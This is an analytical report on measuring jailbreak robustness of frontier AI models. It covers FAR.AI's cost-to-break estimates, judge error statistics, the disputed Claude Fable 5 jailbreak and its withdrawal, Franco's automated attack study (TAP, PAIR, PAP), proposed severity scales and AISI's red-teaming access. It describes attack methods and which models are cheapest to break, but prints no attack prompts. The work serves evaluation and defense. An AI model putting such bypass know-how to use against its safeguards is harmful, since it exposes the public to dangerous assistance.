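Attackers don't need dozens of jailbreaks, however, so FAR.AI also estimates the cost of finding the first one and confirming that it works. In this calculation, an attacker takes attacks in random order and tries each on eight goals. The attacker drops any that succeed on fewer than four, tests the rest until each has had 103 tries, and stops at the first attack that passes. In outline,

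cost ≈ price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried before one passes × correction for near-duplicates.

These are the results for each domain:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
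| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Grok's cyber figure rises from $24 to $206 partly because the second calculation corrects for near-duplicates. If ten working attacks are variations on one idea, counting them as ten separate attacks overstates an attacker's chance of finding that idea by picking at random. The second calculation also gives less weight to attacks that barely passed. Under FAR.AI's formula, an attack that worked on exactly 75% of the goals has slightly more than a one-in-three chance of passing the 103-query test.

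The choice of calculation changes which of Grok's domains looks weakest. Cyber is the cheapest domain to break by the simple average, but by the second method it is the most expensive of the four domains that had any universal jailbreaks. So I wouldn't use these figures to decide whether Grok is weaker on cyber or on chemistry. The comparison between models is more reliable, because Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by either method and stayed cheaper when FAR.AI varied the assumptions.

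All the dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are useful for comparing models, but an attacker starting from nothing could spend much more.

FAR.AI also overstates one result in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested." The $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal attack on Grok in biology.

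### What no successes in 1,000 attacks can show

None of the 1,000 random attacks was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Universal attacks may still exist among the 100 million possible combinations, but this result limits how common they can be.

Suppose a share p of all randomly composed attacks would be universal on a model. As with repeated tries at one goal, n random attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures is the one that would produce them 5% of the time:

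(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Even at that low rate, 100 million combinations would include 300,000 working attacks.

If 0.3% of attacks are universal, an attacker needs to try about 333 on average to find one. FAR.AI estimates that this would cost about $14,200, so it concludes that breaking Claude or GPT this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

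The conversion to dollars is less convincing than the 0.3%. The same $14,200 appears in all 12 cells without a universal jailbreak, although the formula uses each model's own price per query. FAR.AI also gives $14,200 for an attacker who skips the eight-goal screen and runs all 103 queries on every attack. By its formula, screening should cut that to about $1,100 on a model where almost every attack fails the screen, because each attack that fails takes eight queries instead of 103.

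Even $1,100 is well above the cost of breaking Grok or Gemini in any domain where FAR.AI succeeded, so the order of the models doesn't change. But the "over a hundredfold" difference in FAR.AI's announcement is less certain. It also compares a simple average, $58, with a limit from the other calculation.

The 0.3% limit doesn't apply to the expert's attacks, because the rule of three requires random draws from the group it describes. The expert chose 500 attacks deliberately, and on Grok they were about 12 times as likely to be universal as the random ones, so a limit on random attacks is a poor guide to what an expert could do. Applying the rule to the expert's own 500 failures would give a limit of 0.6%, but only for attacks this red-teamer might have composed in the same way, and another expert could devise better ones.

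The limit doesn't apply to adaptive attacks either, which query a model repeatedly and change the attack based on its answers. FAR.AI left them out because running them against so many goals would have been too expensive, but they can be particularly effective against well-defended models. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks.

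A count of universal jailbreaks also leaves out narrower successes, which can be enough for someone who wants the answer to one dangerous question. The table would exclude an attack that worked on 53 of a domain's 72 goals, or one that worked every time on a single goal.

### How the judge's errors affect the 75% threshold

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses to check the judge. Reviewers then re-examined the 84 responses on which the red team members and the judge had disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. According to the final labels, the judge missed 23.6% of the successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

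The correction formula for judge errors shows what these rates could do to the threshold. If α is the true share of goals on which an attack works, an observed rate of 75% means

0.75 = 0.764 × α + 0.023 × (1 − α),

which gives α = 0.727/0.741, or about 98%. FAR.AI doesn't make this calculation, and it assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the attack. If they are, an attack has to work on nearly every goal before FAR.AI is likely to call it universal.

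The 98% is only an illustration. The judge missed 27% of the real successes in explosives, so if its errors were independent, even a perfect attack would be expected to score only 73% there. Yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in explosives on both Grok and Gemini. Some attacks could have passed the threshold by luck, but the judge may also miss fewer successes when an attack produces clear, detailed answers.

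For Grok and Gemini, FAR.AI deliberately sampled about as many judged successes as judged failures. The final labels show that 58 of the 206 judged failures, or 28%, were actually successes. If an attack that scored 75% had the same share of successes among its judged failures, its true success rate would be about 80%.

Either way, FAR.AI probably missed some attacks on Grok and Gemini that worked on more than 75% of a domain's goals, so its counts for those models are more likely too low than too high. The main exception is chemistry, where the judge wrongly counted 7.6% of failures as successes.

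These errors also weaken the result for biology, where the judge missed a third of the real successes. If the errors were independent, an attack that always worked would score 67% in biology on average and would pass the final round less than one time in ten. The absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although the high rate of blocked requests separately suggests that biology is better protected.

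The judge's miss rate for successful attacks on Claude and GPT is unknown. FAR.AI's sample included 100 responses each from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a real success under the final labels, so a miss rate cannot be calculated. The sample included no responses from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5.

In the first round of labelling, people marked five GPT-5.5 responses as successes that the judge had not. The reviewers later decided that none of the five was a success. OpenAI trains its models to give safe partial answers instead of flatly refusing, and these may be especially hard to score.

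The same 200 responses are also evidence that the models were refusing, rather than that the judge was missing successes, because FAR.AI picked them at random from its preliminary attacks and people read them. They found no successes in 100 responses from each of the two older models, so by the rule of three, the average success rate of those attacks was probably below about 3% on each model. This doesn't rule out a rare attack that works nearly every time.

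Knowing how many attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed the first round would help determine whether judge errors caused the zeros. An attack that works on every goal would normally pass that round unless the judge missed about half of its successes. If none passed, judge errors of the size found on Grok and Gemini would be unlikely to explain the zeros.

### How xAI's low rate can also be right

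The copy of xAI's material gives Grok 4.5 a jailbreak compliance rate of 0.73%, which appears to be an average over attempts. This may not conflict with the finding of 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks, because that figure counts the most successful attacks.

A model can have dozens of attacks that work reliably and still have an average attack success rate of about 1%. Suppose FAR.AI had run all 1,000 random attacks on all 360 goals, and each of the 63 universal jailbreaks worked on exactly 54 goals in one domain while every other attempt failed. That would be 3,402 successes (63 × 54) in 360,000 attempts, or 0.9%. The real average was surely higher, since some attacks worked in several domains and others worked part of the time.

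An attacker who can test many attacks will keep the ones that work. For a company worried about that kind of attacker, FAR.AI's result is more useful than an average that includes hundreds of failed attacks.

xAI may also have used weaker attacks. Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of FAR.AI's 360 plain requests at least once in ten tries, which means that between 0.4% and 4.2% of the individual tries succeeded. A rate of 0.73% is within that range, so it would be unsurprising if xAI's attacks did little more than repeat the harmful request. Developers also tend to patch widely shared jailbreak prompts. FAR.AI expected exact copies to work less well for this reason, and wrote new versions of the techniques.

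The mix of requests could also affect the results. Grok 4.5 would look much safer in a test of mostly biology requests than in one about explosives or hacking.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports another FAR.AI test, in which this Chinese open-weight model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests but on up to 99.4% of requests under attack. Open-weight models can be attacked in ways that a closed service may not allow, so the 99.4% figure doesn't predict Grok's rate.

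xAI's mirrored figure for Grok 4.6 is lower still, at 0.04%. That could be a real improvement, or Grok 4.6 could have learned to resist xAI's test attacks and still be vulnerable to FAR.AI's. Running FAR.AI's 63 random and 385 expert jailbreaks on Grok 4.6 would be a cheap way to find out.

### Google's reply and newer models

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that some jailbreaks are more serious than others, so the results don't give a full picture of how safe Gemini is. He added that Google tests its models extensively and uses several layers of protection. xAI, now part of SpaceX, didn't respond to a reporter's request for comment.

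Shah's point about severity is reasonable, because FAR.AI deliberately chose realistic harmful requests rather than the worst imaginable ones, and its experts disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were. The judge checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

According to The Cognitive Revolution, one research group found that jailbreaks cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, while a more recent study by Anthropic researchers found almost no loss in newer frontier models. FAR.AI relies on the newer finding, which seems reasonable for flagship models, but it didn't measure accuracy loss in its test.

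In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading a jailbreak's severity by how much capability it gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). FAR.AI's results provide much evidence about scope, some about ease of deployment and little about the capability gained. A shared scale could help developers agree on what to fix. Gleave said that one developer may treat a universal jailbreak as a top priority while another replies that fixing that kind of problem isn't on its roadmap.

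However, the severity of the requests doesn't explain why Gemini did so much worse than Claude and GPT, because all the models faced the same requests. Google could reasonably argue that the 231 expert jailbreaks are less dangerous than they sound, but it would be harder to argue that Gemini's safeguards were as strong as its rivals'.

FAR.AI plans to add new models as companies release them, and an open-weight section once it settles on a fair standard. The July results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or any Grok model after 4.5, and there is some evidence that the ranking has changed since then.

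In August, the security company F5's monthly index also put Claude Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (F5, 2026), which supports FAR.AI's ranking of those two. But an undated edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* that includes newer models puts Grok 4.7 third, with a security score of 93.31 compared with 98.00 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. F5 sells security products and its score isn't an attack success rate, so this doesn't show that FAR.AI's attacks would fail on Grok 4.7, but it is a good reason not to assume they would work.

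## Conflicting claims about Claude Fable 5

In Claude Fable 5's first four days on sale in June 2026, Anthropic said outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have broken the model, and a government order took it off the market. In July, FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the people making them were counting different things.

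### What Anthropic reported at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, while Fable 5 was sold to the general public with extra classifiers covering topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

In its launch post, Anthropic said that an outside bug bounty, which pays people to find jailbreaks, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that testers spent most of those hours attacking a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, fitted with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Participants in this public part of the bounty made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours, and found two jailbreaks that each worked on one task. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000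 submissions, and none succeeded.

Opus 4.8 was a reasonable stand-in, since both models used the same classifier. But another part of the safeguards, a probe that reads the model's internal activity, has to be trained separately for each model. Participants also had no API access, so unlike paying API customers, they couldn't automate attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block.

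The card describes several other tests. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short, mostly simple hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. An unnamed outside partner tried harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests with 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. Yet the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single-turn requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably through a whole one.

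The partner's 0% result and AISI's success are compatible because the partner used published jailbreaks and AISI developed its own. A buyer who saw only the 0% result might have concluded that single-turn attacks on Fable 5 didn't work. AISI described its findings as interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models based on how long AISI took to succeed.

### The jailbreaker's claim

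Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. As evidence, Pliny offered several screenshots and a text presented as Fable 5's system prompt.

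Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny hadn't jailbroken Fable 5's safety systems. It said Pliny had persuaded the model itself not to refuse, which is possible with nearly all language models, but hadn't got past the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. It added that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

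Part of this dispute is about the word "jailbreak". OpenAI's definition requires only that an attack bypass a model's refusal training. Anthropic's spokesperson said the attack had to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous. This is narrower than the definition Anthropic published in July, which counts training among the safeguards.

Outsiders can't settle the rest of the factual dispute. Anthropic can check its records to see which model wrote an answer, but readers had only Pliny's screenshots and the company's word. SecurityWeek's report also doesn't give the number of failed attempts, so even if every screenshot is genuine, the screenshots show only that such answers were possible, not how often an attacker would get them.

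### Withdrawal and return

The withdrawal followed a different report. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic was given 90 minutes to do so (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

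That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding a narrow potential jailbreak and said the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June after a review with Amazon and the government, adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code, and that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities.

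Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the researchers had used the model as defenders normally would. The administration, however, said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". On 26 June, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the severity as contested. The public evidence favours Anthropic's view that the finding was minor, but most of it comes from Anthropic or from Moussouris, to whom Anthropic had shown the report.

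The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't mean Fable 5 has an overall attack success rate of 1%.

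Schneier (2026) had already summarized the episode more simply in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, telling readers of his security blog that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days." That is true if one bypass of any kind is enough, but it does not show that Fable 5 had lost its protection against cyberattacks in general.

The name "Claude Fable 5" therefore covers at least two deployments with different filters, one before 12 June and one from 1 July. FAR.AI's July results can't confirm or refute what Pliny or Amazon found in June.

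### When another model answers

When Fable 5 blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report, so a user whom Fable 5 turned away might have got the same help from it, unless its own safeguards blocked the request too. Anthropic wouldn't count this as a failure, since it aims to withhold abilities that only its strongest model has, but a company that doesn't want its chatbot to look for vulnerabilities at all would.

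Anthropic's launch documents treat these hand-overs differently. The launch post has a graph showing that Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattack tasks, in tests that ended when a request was blocked. The system card says Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Opus 4.8 takes over. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second tells an app user what help is available.

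The hand-over can also come late. On ExploitBench, the test of Chrome exploits that OpenAI also used, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. A tester would have to decide how to score both what Fable 5 did before the flag and what Opus 4.8 did after it.

Suppose a tester sends 100 disguised harmful requests to Fable 5 in an app. These invented results show who handled them:

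| Handled by | Requests | Harmful help given |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 60 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8, after rerouting | 40 | 10 |

The same 100 responses can produce very different rates:

| Treatment of the 40 rerouted requests | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All count as blocked | 3 / 100 | 3% for Fable 5 |
| Harmful answers count as failures of Fable 5 | (3 + 10) / 100 | 13% for Fable 5 |
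| They count as results for Opus 4.8 | 3 / 60 and 10 / 40 | 5% for Fable 5, 25% for Opus 4.8 |

For a company choosing the app, 13% is the relevant figure, because its staff would see all 13 harmful answers. The 3% figure measures only how often an attacker gets harmful help from Fable 5 itself. An API customer would also measure 3% on these requests with rerouting off, the default setting.

The last row is the least useful for comparing the two models. Fable 5's classifiers selected the 40 requests that Opus 4.8 received, so the 25% figure is weak evidence of how Opus 4.8 would do on all 100. The 5% figure has the opposite bias, because it excludes the requests the classifiers rated most dangerous.

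To calculate any of these rates, testers have to record which model answered each request, which was difficult in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting Fable 5 or a weaker model under its name. Several independent organisations said they couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5.

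Blocking can also vary by customer. Since October, security professionals who pass Anthropic's vetting have been able to use its newer models with fewer blocks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An attack success rate measured on such an account wouldn't apply to an ordinary one.

### Franco's test of 7,826 harmful requests

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), by Nicola Franco, head of the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is the largest outside measurement of Fable 5 from June. It used four families of automated attack and 7,826 attacker goals in ten categories of harm. A panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success and decided by majority vote. The most effective attack succeeded on 11.5% of goals for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. In total, the panel confirmed 1,620 harmful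 answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5.

The study is dated 15 June, so Franco presumably tested Fable 5 during the few days before its withdrawal. The results don't cover the classifier that Anthropic added in July.

Franco later revised the study as *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). One of the three original judges had confirmed 99% to 100% of the answers it saw, so in practice a success needed only one of the other two to agree. The new panel has five judges from different companies, and at least four must agree. The confirmed totals fell to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and 620 for Fable 5. These are the revised rates:

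| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP: an attacker model explores many versions of a prompt and drops the weak ones | 8.52% | 5.02% |
| PAIR: an attacker model keeps rewriting a prompt that failed | 7.66% | 4.70% |
| PAP: one rewrite that uses persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% |

The results in the PAIR row aren't directly comparable, because a technical fault stopped the run on Fable 5 after 27 of the study's 55 subcategories, while Opus 4.8 was tested on 38. Franco calls Fable 5's 4.70% a lower bound, but only the number of successes, 177, is a lower bound. Finishing the run could have raised or lowered the percentage, depending on how Fable 5 handled the other 28 subcategories.

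PAIR succeeded more often on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8 for ethical and social harms such as hate speech (9.2% against 6.4%), but less often for privacy (2.4% against 4.6%). The PAIR runs appear to be comparable for both categories.

The TAP results, which cover all 7,826 goals for both models, also depend heavily on the kind of harm. TAP succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity goals for Opus 4.8 and 0.6% for Fable 5, as expected if Fable 5's new classifiers were working. On ethical and social harms, which those classifiers don't target, the rates were nearly the same, at 8.0% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.

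### Empty replies in Franco's results

Franco reached the models through a hosted gateway and doesn't mention that Fable 5 can pass requests to Opus 4.8. He reports that many attempts returned no text, and he counted these as not harmful. Across TAP and PAP combined, Opus 4.8 replied in 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 in 56.1%.

If the empty replies were blocks, this matches the first rule in the invented example and fairly measures an API deployment with rerouting off. An empty reply could also be a technical failure, which isn't evidence about safety. If the gateway had rerouting on, some of the harmful answers credited to Fable 5 may have come from Opus 4.8. Franco's paper doesn't record which model served each reply, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

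Among attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rate was 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5's apparent advantage against this attack comes largely from the fact that it more often declines to reply. The advantage is still real because a blocked request does no harm, so 5.02% is the relevant rate for someone who runs Fable 5 without rerouting.

With rerouting on, the advantage could disappear. The two TAP rates for Fable 5 imply that about 3,790 of its 7,826 attempts got no reply. Suppose all of these were blocks, an app had sent them to Opus 4.8, and TAP had succeeded on them at Opus 4.8's overall rate of 8.52%. That would add about 323 successes to Fable 5's 393, for a combined rate of

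(393 + 323) / 7,826 ≈ 9.1%,

which is slightly worse than using Opus 4.8 alone. This is only an illustration, since the blocked requests may have been easier or harder than average for Opus 4.8. It does show that an API test with rerouting off can make the app look considerably safer than it is.

Blocking doesn't account for the gap on PAP, however, because PAP succeeded on 3.1% of the attempts that got a reply from Opus 4.8 and 0.7% of those that got a reply from Fable 5.

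Franco's conclusion that these models "remain reliably breakable" needs qualification. An attacker who tries thousands of goals will almost certainly get some harmful answers, but one with a single goal would usually have failed with any of these attacks. The goals also include requests about copyright and medical advice, which many people would consider much less harmful than malware. Franco acknowledges that nobody has checked the judges' verdicts against human ones on a large scale.

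### Anthropic's severity scale

The June dispute was mostly about how much a jailbreak mattered, and the AI industry had no agreed way to measure that. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

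The level depends on scores on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What gets a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Output at the level of an expert, or a big saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | One technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Works in one or two tries |
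| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if a jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the process at CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had gotten a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would now be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

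A jailbreak's success rate therefore doesn't determine its severity grade. The rate measures how often attacks work on a set of goals, while the grade measures how much one technique would help an attacker. A jailbreak that always gets a model to explain a well-known flaw has a 100% success rate on that goal but a severity of CJS-0, and one that uncovers a critical new flaw in only 0.1% of tries could be graded high.

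Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, while Franco's judges confirmed 1,282 harmful answers from it. These findings can both be right, since an answer can be harmful without giving an attacker any important new ability. Franco's combined success rate for TAP and PAP was 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, but he used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

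### Should a developer define the scale?

Anthropic has good reasons to be involved. It knows what its model can do without safeguards, which outsiders need to know to judge what a jailbreak unlocks. It can quickly test whether other models do the same thing, and it sees new jailbreaks early through its reporting programme. Software security has long had a comparable scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to it for lessons.

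The four axes also don't look designed to excuse Anthropic, because CNAS proposed a similar set before Anthropic published its first outline. The CNAS set covers how universal a jailbreak is, whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can reproduce it. CNAS likewise gives less weight to capabilities already available elsewhere.

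The main objection concerns who does the scoring. Anthropic said that other models could match everything in Amazon's report. If so, the jailbreak that led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's product provided no capability gain and would be graded CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. That grade may well be right, but it depends almost entirely on one comparison that Anthropic ran itself. The rule against lowering a grade offers little protection, because it applies only after someone has scored the axes.

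A second problem is that the baseline moves. As competitors release stronger models, the same jailbreak scores lower, even if all of those models give attackers dangerous help. Each developer could then truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model added little.

CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and grade it. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest, although the government was also a party to the June dispute. The Frontier Model Forum's similar proposal in November spreads the work across the industry, but the companies whose products would be graded still write the rules. Under either arrangement, developers could reduce the problem by publishing the axis scores and the list of baseline models, which they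 could do without revealing the jailbreak.

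## Who may test closed models and what they may publish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, regularly tries to jailbreak models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, often before release. The developers voluntarily give it access that no customer has. Most other outsiders need a developer's permission to run similar tests, and some have to keep their results secret.

### AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

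AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI found a universal jailbreak with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak elicited prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received had a configuration issue. OpenAI says the final version blocked every verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak that other outside red-teamers found in separate tests, but this doesn't show whether AISI's jailbreak still worked.

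AISI tested GPT-5.6 in rounds before its July release, and OpenAI strengthened the system between rounds. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's card that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks often took AISI only hours to develop, and they didn't appear to make the model worse at public hacking benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

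Four private red-teaming organisations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. This is compatible with AISI's expectation, because fixing known jailbreaks doesn't remove unknown ones.

Neither of AISI's results is an attack success rate for the model. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every request in OpenAI's set, but that 100% is the rate for the best attack AISI found, on a set whose size OpenAI doesn't state, against safeguards that OpenAI later changed.

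OpenAI asks testers to look for universal jailbreaks because, it argues, serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn would face rapidly rising costs and get worse results. This priority is sensible for cybersecurity but less helpful to a company worried about a single abusive or fraudulent answer.

### What the 83% measures

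The GPT-5.6 card also contains a success rate of 83.0%, which is easy to mistake for AISI's result. OpenAI obtained this figure by taking the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search and measuring how many tasks the model could then complete on CyberGym, a benchmark based on real software vulnerabilities.

| Condition | CyberGym success rate |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking off | 83.0% |
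| Jailbreak, in OpenAI's first internal tests of the safeguards | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak, after OpenAI added mitigations | 0% |

The 83.0% shows that the model kept almost all of its hacking ability when jailbroken. It doesn't measure how often the jailbreak got past the safeguards, because OpenAI had switched blocking off.

The 10.0% figure is much closer to an attack success rate. It is the share of tasks, each involving hundreds of actions, that an attacker could complete while getting past all the safeguards. This is a stricter test than checking for one harmful answer, so the success rate on single requests could be much higher.

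The final 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI had just worked to stop. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 is a good reason not to extend that figure to other attacks.

### Access that the public doesn't have

AISI's work with OpenAI goes back further than these two models. From May 2025, it tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) lists the access that AISI received:

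| Access | Why a result might not carry over to a public account |
|---|---|
| Prototypes of safeguards | The released version may be stronger or weaker |
| "Helpful-only" models with certain guardrails removed | The public model may refuse before any filter has to act |
| OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse | A public user has to guess where the limits are |
| The reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors | A public user can't see why an attempt failed |
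| Some mitigations and enforcement switched off | A public user faces all the layers together, and may lose the account |

For GPT-5.6, AISI again saw the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and learned in real time how the classifiers labelled each message. OpenAI gave the four private organisations similar feedback through a special version of its API.

This access mostly makes jailbreaks easier to find, so the time AISI needed is a poor estimate of how long a member of the public would take. But an attacker doesn't need the same access to use a jailbreak that somebody has already found. The same prompts could work from an ordinary account if they get past all the released safeguards, though they might fail immediately if AISI found them with a filter switched off. A reader therefore needs to know which safeguards were on in the final, successful test, as well as what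 help the testers had.

Account bans complicate this further, because OpenAI disabled them for AISI during the 2025 tests. Towards the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI expects it would have caught and eventually banned a real attacker.

How much protection this gives depends on how easily an attacker can replace an account. Suppose each attempt carries a 2% chance of a ban, and developing a jailbreak takes 100 attempts. The chance of finishing on one account is 0.98^100, or about 13%. An attacker who can open new accounts and remember what they learned would lose only about two accounts on average. (These numbers are invented, and a developer might link the new accounts to the old one.)

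Privileged access can also reveal problems that ordinary users could exploit. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in 2025, some describing configuration flaws that let people enter or extract malicious content without triggering moderation. OpenAI fixed these, and AISI judged that the safeguards as a whole had become substantially stronger.

### Hours of effort and success rates

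AISI often reports how long a jailbreak took to find. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of its team, gives several examples:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Same model: other harmful requests against a narrow set of biological misuse requests | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
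| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |

Davies says the domains differ because developers have invested in protecting against selected kinds of misuse. This explains why people on social media can quickly get a model to say something toxic even when its system card describes it as very robust. A buyer who reads that a model withstood five hours of attack should check whether the attack tested for the kind of harm they care about.

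Investment also seems to matter more than general ability. In data from a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models tended to be only slightly more robust. Scores on a science benchmark explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so a buyer can't assume a more capable model is much harder to jailbreak.

Despite the improvements, AISI had jailbroken every model it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly describes vulnerabilities in every system tested, and a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

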